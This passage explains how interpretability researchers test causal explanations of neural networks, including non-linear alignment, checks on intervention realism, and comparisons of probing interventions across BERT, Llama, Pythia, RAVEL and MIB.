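Keeping every altered vector within the real range still wouldn't guarantee a correct explanation. Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, but the theory of causal abstraction would permit any reversible function, including a curved one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with this freedom, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

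- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- every layer keeps different inputs distinct;
- at every layer, some vector leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

The AND network shows why so much freedom is a problem. Consider an algorithm that first checks whether p and q are equal, and then outputs true if they are equal and p is 1. This is a valid way to compute AND, but the network doesn't compare its inputs anywhere. A curved, reversible function can nevertheless assign new coordinates to the four hidden vectors:

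| Input | Equal? | p |
|---|---|---|
| [1,1] | 1 | 1 |
| [1,0] | 0 | 1 |
| [0,1] | 0 | 0 |
| [0,0] | 1 | 0 |

Swapping the "equal" coordinate from [0,0] into [1,0] gives (1, 1), which the function turns back into the hidden vector for [1,1]. The network then outputs "true", as the algorithm predicts. The swap works for all sixteen pairs, and every altered vector is one the network produces. No single direction in the hidden layer can achieve this. The comparison of p and q takes place in the function the researcher added.

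Sutter and colleagues also found that gradient descent can learn such functions. They used reversible neural networks as alignment functions for Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the IOI task. The swaps reached 100% accuracy in models with random weights, which can't do the task. They measured accuracy on held-out examples, so an ordinary test set did not expose the problem. On the equality task that Geiger and colleagues used to test distributed alignment search, the non-linear functions reached over 80% in an untrained network and removed the differences between layers that rotations had revealed.

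The experiments did not succeed with every algorithm. When the hypothesis was that the network stores the first object, accuracy stayed near 50% even with the non-linear functions. Sutter and colleagues think their functions were too small for this case, since the hidden layers do seem to contain the object's identity. Their theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists, but training may not find it.

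Restricting the search to rotations avoids the worst of this problem. In the largest Pythia model, a rotation came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, as the model became able to do the task. But the restriction assumes something about how networks store information, and the recurrent networks that mark position by magnitude violate that assumption. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex the function may be. Simpler functions sufficed as training progressed, so reporting accuracy at several levels of complexity, in both trained and random networks, is more informative than reporting a single high score.

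### Checks a researcher can run

Researchers can first measure how far the altered vectors are from real ones, and compare this with the distance between real vectors. It isn't enough to check that each unit stays within its usual range. Grant and colleagues give the example of a network with the output

y = a − b + 0.5c + 0.5d

in which a and b are always equal on real inputs and therefore cancel. Take the base (1, 1, 1, 1), for which y is 1, and the source (3, 3, −1, −1), for which y is −1. Swapping only b gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1, the same output as the source, although b normally has no net effect. All four values are ordinary, but the combination of a = 1 and b = 3 is not. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practice, but a measure that looks at all the units together would detect it.

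Distance alone doesn't show whether a divergence matters. In the ReLU example, both altered vectors are 0.87 from the nearest real class A vector, but only one activates the silent unit. A researcher can distinguish them with an audit of activation patterns, recording which units are active on real inputs of the intended class and then looking for others that become active after the edit. Here the researcher would find u3 for B1 and none for B2.

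Another option is to move the altered vector back to the real range and see whether the effect survives. Because a convex hull can include vectors that the network never produces, Grant and colleagues suggest a more local method, which also tests whether the divergence is harmless:

1. Find the real vectors of the intended class that are closest to the altered one.
2. Find the main directions in which those neighbours vary, and project the altered vector onto them.
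3. Call the difference between the altered vector and its projection v.
4. Add v to many real vectors, and treat the divergence as harmless if the output hardly changes.

The result depends on which output the researcher measures. For B1 in the ReLU example, v is (0, 0, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the four real vectors doesn't change any of their classes, so the divergence would count as harmless in a test based on classes, despite the silent unit. But the scores do change, from 0.25 to 0.5 for A1 and from 0.5 to 1 for A2, so a researcher should measure scores or probabilities as well as classes.

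Testing an edit in several contexts can reveal dormant changes. The researcher repeats the edit with different surrounding text and checks whether the output changes as it does for real inputs with the intended property. In the three-class example, she would notice the unwanted C only if she included a context with t between 0.75 and 1.25.

For learned directions, Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because every earlier component at that position has to write to it and can't bypass the swap. They also recommend checking which components write to the direction and which read from it. In GPT-2, the heads already known to supply the order of the names wrote to the direction the researchers had found for it.

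## Which interventions do best when tested against each other?

On the input [1,1], the AND network outputs "true", with O = 0.08. The table lists how each kind of intervention on the hidden layer affects that output, what a researcher would probably conclude, and whether the assumption behind that conclusion holds.

| Intervention on [1,1] | Result | Likely conclusion | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
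| Set h1 to zero | O = −0.52, "false" | The network needs h1 | Zero stands for absence. It doesn't, since an arbitrary offset changes the result. |
| Set h1 to its mean | O = −0.22, "false" | The network needs h1's information about the input | The mean removes only information. But it is also too small to reach the threshold. |
| Hold h1 at 0.7 | O = 0.18, "true" | The task doesn't need h1's information | The constant leaves the mechanism alone. In effect it lowers the threshold, so the conclusion holds for the task but not for how the network normally works. |
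| Add noise to both units (σ = 0.1) | The answer changes 29% of the time | The network represents this input weakly | Sensitivity reflects information. Here it reflects the distance to the threshold. |
| Mask: give h1 its value from [0,1] | O = −0.86, "false" | h1 stores p | Each unit belongs to one concept. It doesn't, and the reverse swap fails. |
| Rotate, then swap one coordinate from [0,1] | O = −1.20, "false" | That direction stores p | p has a direction of its own. It does. |
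| Project out the probe's direction for p | O = −1.20, "false" | The network uses p | Zero along the direction means "no information". Here it means that p is 0, though the conclusion is still right. |
| Change p's filler from 1 to 0 | O = −1.20, "false" | p is a separate part of the hidden layer | The parts add up. They do. |

The last three interventions produce the same vector here, though not on every input or in every network.

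We can check these conclusions because we know the network's weights. For a language model, researchers need a score they can compute without already knowing how the model works. Some train additional probes to read the altered representation, while others look at the model's output.

### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) call an intervention complete if it fully changes the target property, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. They measure both with validation probes that play no part in the intervention and are trained on separate data, using only unaltered representations.

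Let P be the probabilities that the validation probe gives to the values of the target property after the intervention, and P* the probabilities it should give if the intervention worked perfectly. The distance d between them is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0 if they are identical and at most 1. For an intervention that sets the property to a new value,

completeness = 1 − d(P, P*)

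where P* gives the new value a probability of 1. For an intervention that removes the property,

completeness = 1 − [k/(k − 1)] × d(P, P*)

where P* gives each of the k possible values the same probability, and the factor in front makes the lowest possible score 0.

Canby and colleagues expect the validation probe to assign equal probability to every value after a perfect removal, so P* is uniform. P* doesn't follow how common the values are because neither the network nor the probe has trained on erased vectors. A probe trained on them would learn to guess the most common value.

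For selectivity, they compare a probe for another property before and after the intervention:

selectivity = 1 − d(Q_after, Q_before)/m

Here m is the largest change possible from the starting probabilities. If the probe gave "singular" a probability of 0.9 before and 0.6 after, d is 0.3, m is 0.9 and selectivity is 0.67. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

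Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low whenever either score is low. An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective, but its completeness is close to 0, so its reliability is too.

In the AND network, suppose a validation probe uses u·h as the probability that p is 1. Projecting [1,1] to zero changes this probability to 0. As a removal, this has a completeness of 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. Changing p's filler to 0 gives the same vector but has a completeness of 1, because that edit was meant to set p to 0. Projecting to the mean gives a probability of 0.5 and also has a completeness of 1. A removal can therefore score badly even if it deletes every trace of the original value, because the probe may give the same confident answer for every input.

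### Setting a new value or erasing the old one

Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences from Wikipedia such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", in which BERT has to prefer "locks" to "lock". The target property is the grammatical number of the subject, "boy". The other property is the number of the noun just before the blank, here "keys", if that noun isn't the subject. BERT chose the right verb form 98.62% of the time.

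The comparison covered six methods. INLP and RLACE remove the subject's grammatical number by projection. RLACE trains the projection and a linear classifier against each other to find the smallest set of directions whose removal stops the classifier from predicting the number. AlterRep uses INLP's classifiers to set the other number instead. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack come from research on fooling image classifiers. They use the gradient of a small neural-network probe to change the activations, each by at most a limit ε, until the probe predicts the other number.

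Every method has a setting for its strength. These are the results in the last layer, at the setting that gave each method its highest reliability:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | sets a new value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | sets a new value, non-linear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | sets a new value, non-linear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
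| PGD | sets a new value, non-linear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | removes, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | removes, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Making an intervention stronger generally raised its completeness and lowered its selectivity. The three gradient methods could reach almost perfect completeness, but at that strength they also changed the validation probe's output for the other noun. The two removal methods were not very complete at any strength.

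The comparison between AlterRep and INLP is the most informative because both use the same classifiers. INLP's completeness of 0.33 means that the validation probe still gave one of the two numbers a probability of about 83% on average, but the score doesn't show which one. If it was the original number, INLP failed to remove it. If it was the same number for every sentence, the information may be gone, and the fault may lie in projecting to zero instead of to the mean.

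Canby and colleagues suggest a related explanation. Changing "boy" to plural gives "boys", a real input with its own representation, but no English noun lacks number. A vector with number erased therefore corresponds to no sentence, and the validation probe was not trained on anything like it. They still consider their framework fair to both kinds of method. But if their explanation is right, part of INLP's low score comes from how the probe responds to unusual vectors. BERT's later layers may respond to them just as unreliably.

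#### Early and late layers

The ranking depends on the layer. The best gradient method was more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. PGD and FGSM had the highest reliability overall, in layer 4. INLP and RLACE were the least reliable almost everywhere. No method was reliable in all twelve layers.

Canby and colleagues think BERT may represent number less linearly in its early and middle layers than in its late ones. This makes sense, because the output is a linear function of the last representation, whereas earlier representations pass through many non-linear steps first. Results on linear representations in the last layer may therefore not hold in earlier layers. The comparison also used non-linear validation probes, but linear ones gave the same ranking of methods in each layer.

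#### Does reliability predict behaviour?

Canby and colleagues also passed the altered last-layer representations to BERT's output. At most settings, AlterRep made BERT choose the wrong verb form almost every time. For most methods, the effect on accuracy grew with reliability. Both results would be expected if BERT uses the subject's number to choose the verb.

The gradient methods were an exception. At their most reliable setting, they reduced accuracy less than AlterRep did. They matched its effect only at higher strengths, where they were nearly complete but much less selective. Someone who chose the strength by its effect on the output would therefore pick one that also disturbs the other noun's number.

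### Steering with the model's own output

AlterRep and the gradient methods all need a probe to tell them which way to move the representation. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, use the model's output instead. Suppose the model is about to continue "The key" with "is", and we want it to treat the subject as plural. Their method, HDMI, takes the difference between the logits of the two words,

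L = logit("are") − logit("is")

and changes the representation in small steps in the direction that raises L fastest. In the last layer, this direction is simply the output weights for "are" minus the output weights for "is". It is the same for every sentence with this pair of words.

When the researchers only raised the new word's logit, without subtracting the other word's, completeness on the Wikipedia sentences fell from 0.94 to 0.74 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while selectivity stayed at 0.81. A change that raises one word's logit may raise the other's even more.

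They compared HDMI with three of the earlier methods in the last layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, a model about a hundredth of its size. These are the results on the Wikipedia sentences:

| Method | Llama: completeness | Selectivity | Reliability | Pythia: completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
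| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

(For PGD in Pythia, the paper's appendix repeats the Llama figures to four decimal places, which is probably a copying error.)

AlterRep did better than the gradient methods in Llama, as it had in BERT, but worse in Pythia. Khorasani and colleagues point out that the older methods depend on how good their probes are. On some tasks, the probes for Pythia were only about 70% accurate at first, so the researchers had to train them on more data.

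They also used tasks from CausalGym, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical property. This table gives reliability on a selection of them, for Llama and then for Pythia:

| Task | HDMI | AlterRep | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, after a relative clause | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.77 / 1.00 |
| Verb number, after a prepositional phrase | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.91 / 0.51 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.36 / 0.92 |
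| "Themselves" or "himself", after a prepositional phrase | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.79 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.94 | 0.40 / 0.76 |
| Subordinate clauses, with a prepositional phrase | 0.95 / 0.85 | 0.93 / 0.70 | 0.97 / 0.23 | 0.69 / 0.41 |
| Cleft sentences ("It was … that") | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.84 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 0.98 |
| Subject gaps (after words such as "who") | 0.63 / 1.00 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.96 / 0.51 | 0.95 / 0.30 |

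HDMI was the most consistent method across the two models, but not always the best. On subject gaps in Llama, it changed the target completely but had a selectivity of only 0.47, so both FGSM and PGD did much better.

HDMI changes the output by design, whatever the representation contains, so its consistency doesn't make it a good test of whether a model uses a property. In the AND network, the direction that raises O fastest adds equal amounts to h1 and h2. Turning [0,1] into "true" this way means adding just over 0.60 to each, which raises p from 0 to about 0.77 and q from 1 to about 1.36. The output is now "true", but the edit has changed both inputs to values they could never really take. The filler swap would have set p to 1 and left q as it was.

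### Scores that depend on another probe

A validation probe, like any other probe, can detect information that the network doesn't use. In the network that adds three digits, one unit holds i + j but has an output weight of zero. Changing that unit to hold a different subtotal would be perfectly complete and selective, giving a reliability of 1, but it wouldn't change the output.

The validation probe may also resemble the probe behind the intervention. Both learn the same property from similar sentences, so they may rely on the same correlated features, and an edit that changes one probe's prediction will often change the other's. This makes AlterRep's completeness of 1.00 in BERT less impressive. HDMI has an advantage here because it doesn't use a probe. Canby and colleagues reduce the problem by training their validation probes on a sample in which the grammatical numbers of the two nouns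 are independent. They deliberately keep the correlation in the data used for the interventions because it would usually be present in practice.

Selectivity covers only the properties that someone has trained a probe for. Canby and colleagues tested one such property, the number of the other noun, but about 83% of the sentences had no other noun. On CausalGym, Khorasani and colleagues checked which kind of preposition occurred most recently in the prompt, but a prompt such as "John walked because" has no preposition. In several tasks, including verb number after a relative clause, every method in both models had a selectivity of exactly 1.00. The probe probably had almost nothing to detect in those tasks, since four such different methods are unlikely to have all left everything else intact. If so, the reliability scores there mostly repeat the completeness scores.

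Measuring the output as well can guard against the first problem, and Canby and colleagues did this for BERT's last layer. Khorasani and colleagues give a few examples of edited text, but their scores come only from validation probes. Measuring the target word's probability would add little for HDMI, because HDMI is trained to raise it. They could have tested other words that depend on the same property but that HDMI didn't optimise.

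### RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids validation probes by asking the model several questions about the same thing. Its dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes, such as a city's country, continent, language and time zone.

To test whether part of a representation stores a city's continent, researchers run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replace that part with the corresponding part from a prompt about Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". They then make the same swap in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended, and the Iso score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged. These scores correspond to completeness and selectivity, but both are based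 on the model's own answers. The overall score is their arithmetic mean.

Huang and colleagues used Llama2-7B and intervened on the residual stream at the last token of the name. They compared several ways of choosing what to swap:

- the whole vector;
- principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most;
- features from a sparse autoencoder;
- the directions that an adversarial probe, similar to RLACE, needs to predict the attribute;
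- units chosen by a learned mask;
- directions found by distributed alignment search (DAS).

They also trained versions of the mask and of DAS to change the target attribute and preserve the others at the same time. The table gives each method's overall score in percent, at its best layer, on names and on prompts not used in training.

| What the swap replaces | New names | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
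| Whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Probe directions | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask over units | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS directions | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Mask, trained on both goals | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS, trained on both goals | 60.1 | 65.6 |

DAS beat the mask over units under both kinds of training. This matches the result in the AND network, where only a rotation could isolate p. The probe's directions also did worse than those DAS found, even though the experimenters swapped the values along them instead of deleting them. A probe can therefore yield poor directions even when the intervention avoids the problems of erasure.

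The overall score is the simple average of Cause and Iso, so a swap that did nothing could score up to 50%, with a Cause of 0 and an Iso of up to 100%. The harmonic mean that Canby and colleagues use would give such a swap 0. About half the scores in the table are at or below 50%. A score near 50% is not enough to show that a method has found anything without the separate Cause and Iso scores.

DAS also has an advantage in this test because it is trained to maximise the Cause score, and the version trained on both goals optimises everything the test measures. Testing on unseen names and prompts rules out memorisation, but not the other problems of trained interventions.

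#### Which attributes come apart

Swapping more dimensions generally raised Cause and lowered Iso, the same trade-off that Canby and colleagues found. The results also depended on which attributes were being separated. When ordinary DAS changed a city's continent, it also changed the time zone in 62% of cases. Training on both goals largely prevented this, but it couldn't separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. All the supervised methods had trouble with these pairs.

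Llama2-7B itself may not keep these attributes apart. For such pairs, the model would be the cause of low selectivity, rather than a defect in the intervention. A single method's score can't distinguish these explanations, but low selectivity across several methods is reasonable evidence that the model is the cause, because the methods have different training goals.

In the version trained on both goals, the directions for "country" from early layers didn't work on unseen cities. The Cause score was already fairly high from layer 8, while the Iso score rose from 0.5 there to 0.8 at layer 16, the best layer, which is halfway through the model. Linear swaps therefore became more precise between these two layers. In BERT, by contrast, AlterRep overtook the non-linear methods only in the last three layers.

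### MIB and its leaderboard

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, has one track for finding circuits and another, similar to RAVEL, for locating causal variables. In the second track, methods have to find the features of a representation that carry a variable from a hypothesised algorithm. DAS again did best there, while sparse autoencoder features, which are meant to be more meaningful, did no better than ordinary units.

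In the circuit track, entrants either score the importance of each component or connection, or submit several circuits of different sizes. The evaluators measure how faithful the circuit is at each size and calculate the area under the resulting curve, so a method can't do well just by finding a good circuit at one size.

Learned masks and attribution methods, which estimate the effect of each connection from gradients, did best in this track. Attribution's success is somewhat surprising, because Bhaskar and colleagues found edge pruning far more faithful than the attribution method EAP on indirect object identification. But they compared circuits at a single high sparsity. Comparing methods across many circuit sizes suits attribution better, since one set of attribution scores provides a circuit of any size, while a mask trained for one size may not be much use at another.

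These results rank methods for choosing components, but they don't show which replacement value is best for ablating the rest. Li and Janson tested that more directly.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad et al., 2025) reports that three teams at the workshop, using eight methods, made notable gains over the original results in finding circuits. The gains came from combining methods and from regularisation, which penalises overly complicated solutions.

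One entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025), combined the scores that different methods gave each connection, for example by taking their average, minimum or maximum. It also used the scores from EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP, as the starting point for a second method. If combining methods helps, the methods probably make different mistakes, and a circuit found by one method is likely to contain some connections that another would leave out. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task: IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) searched for whole paths from input to output instead of scoring connections separately.

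Only one team entered the track on causal variables, and it improved the results with two methods that used low-dimensional and non-linear projections. The gain from non-linear projections needs a control on an untrained model, because Sutter and colleagues found that non-linear functions worked well on untrained models. Arad and colleagues say the leaderboard will stay open to new entries in both tracks.

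### Comparisons that are still missing

DAS did best in RAVEL and in MIB's track on causal variables, and AlterRep did best in BERT's last layer, but no test seems to include both. Canby and colleagues didn't use interchange interventions, partly because these need pairs of matching inputs for training. RAVEL uses only interchange interventions, so it doesn't include AlterRep or any method that erases a property.

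Erasure may also deserve retesting, because Canby and colleagues tested only INLP and RLACE. Mean projection and LEACE, which both centre their edits on the mean, did much less collateral damage than INLP when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared the three. Nobody seems to have measured the completeness and selectivity of either method against methods that set a new value.

None of these tests includes random noise or tensor-product edits. Researchers have compared noise with other ways of corrupting a prompt. In small recurrent networks, Csordás and colleagues compared edits to position-scaled token vectors with a version of DAS. But no one seems to have compared tensor-product edits with null-space projection, or either of them with noise, on the same task in the same model.

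Verb agreement would be a good task for such a comparison, because researchers have already used it to test ablating units, learning masks, erasing grammatical number and setting it to a new value. But the studies used different models and measures. De Cao and colleagues learned masks in an LSTM and measured how often they reversed the verb's number. Canby and colleagues compared erasing number with changing it in BERT, and reported both probe scores and the drop in accuracy. Khorasani and colleagues tested HDMI in Llama and Pythia and reported only probe scores.
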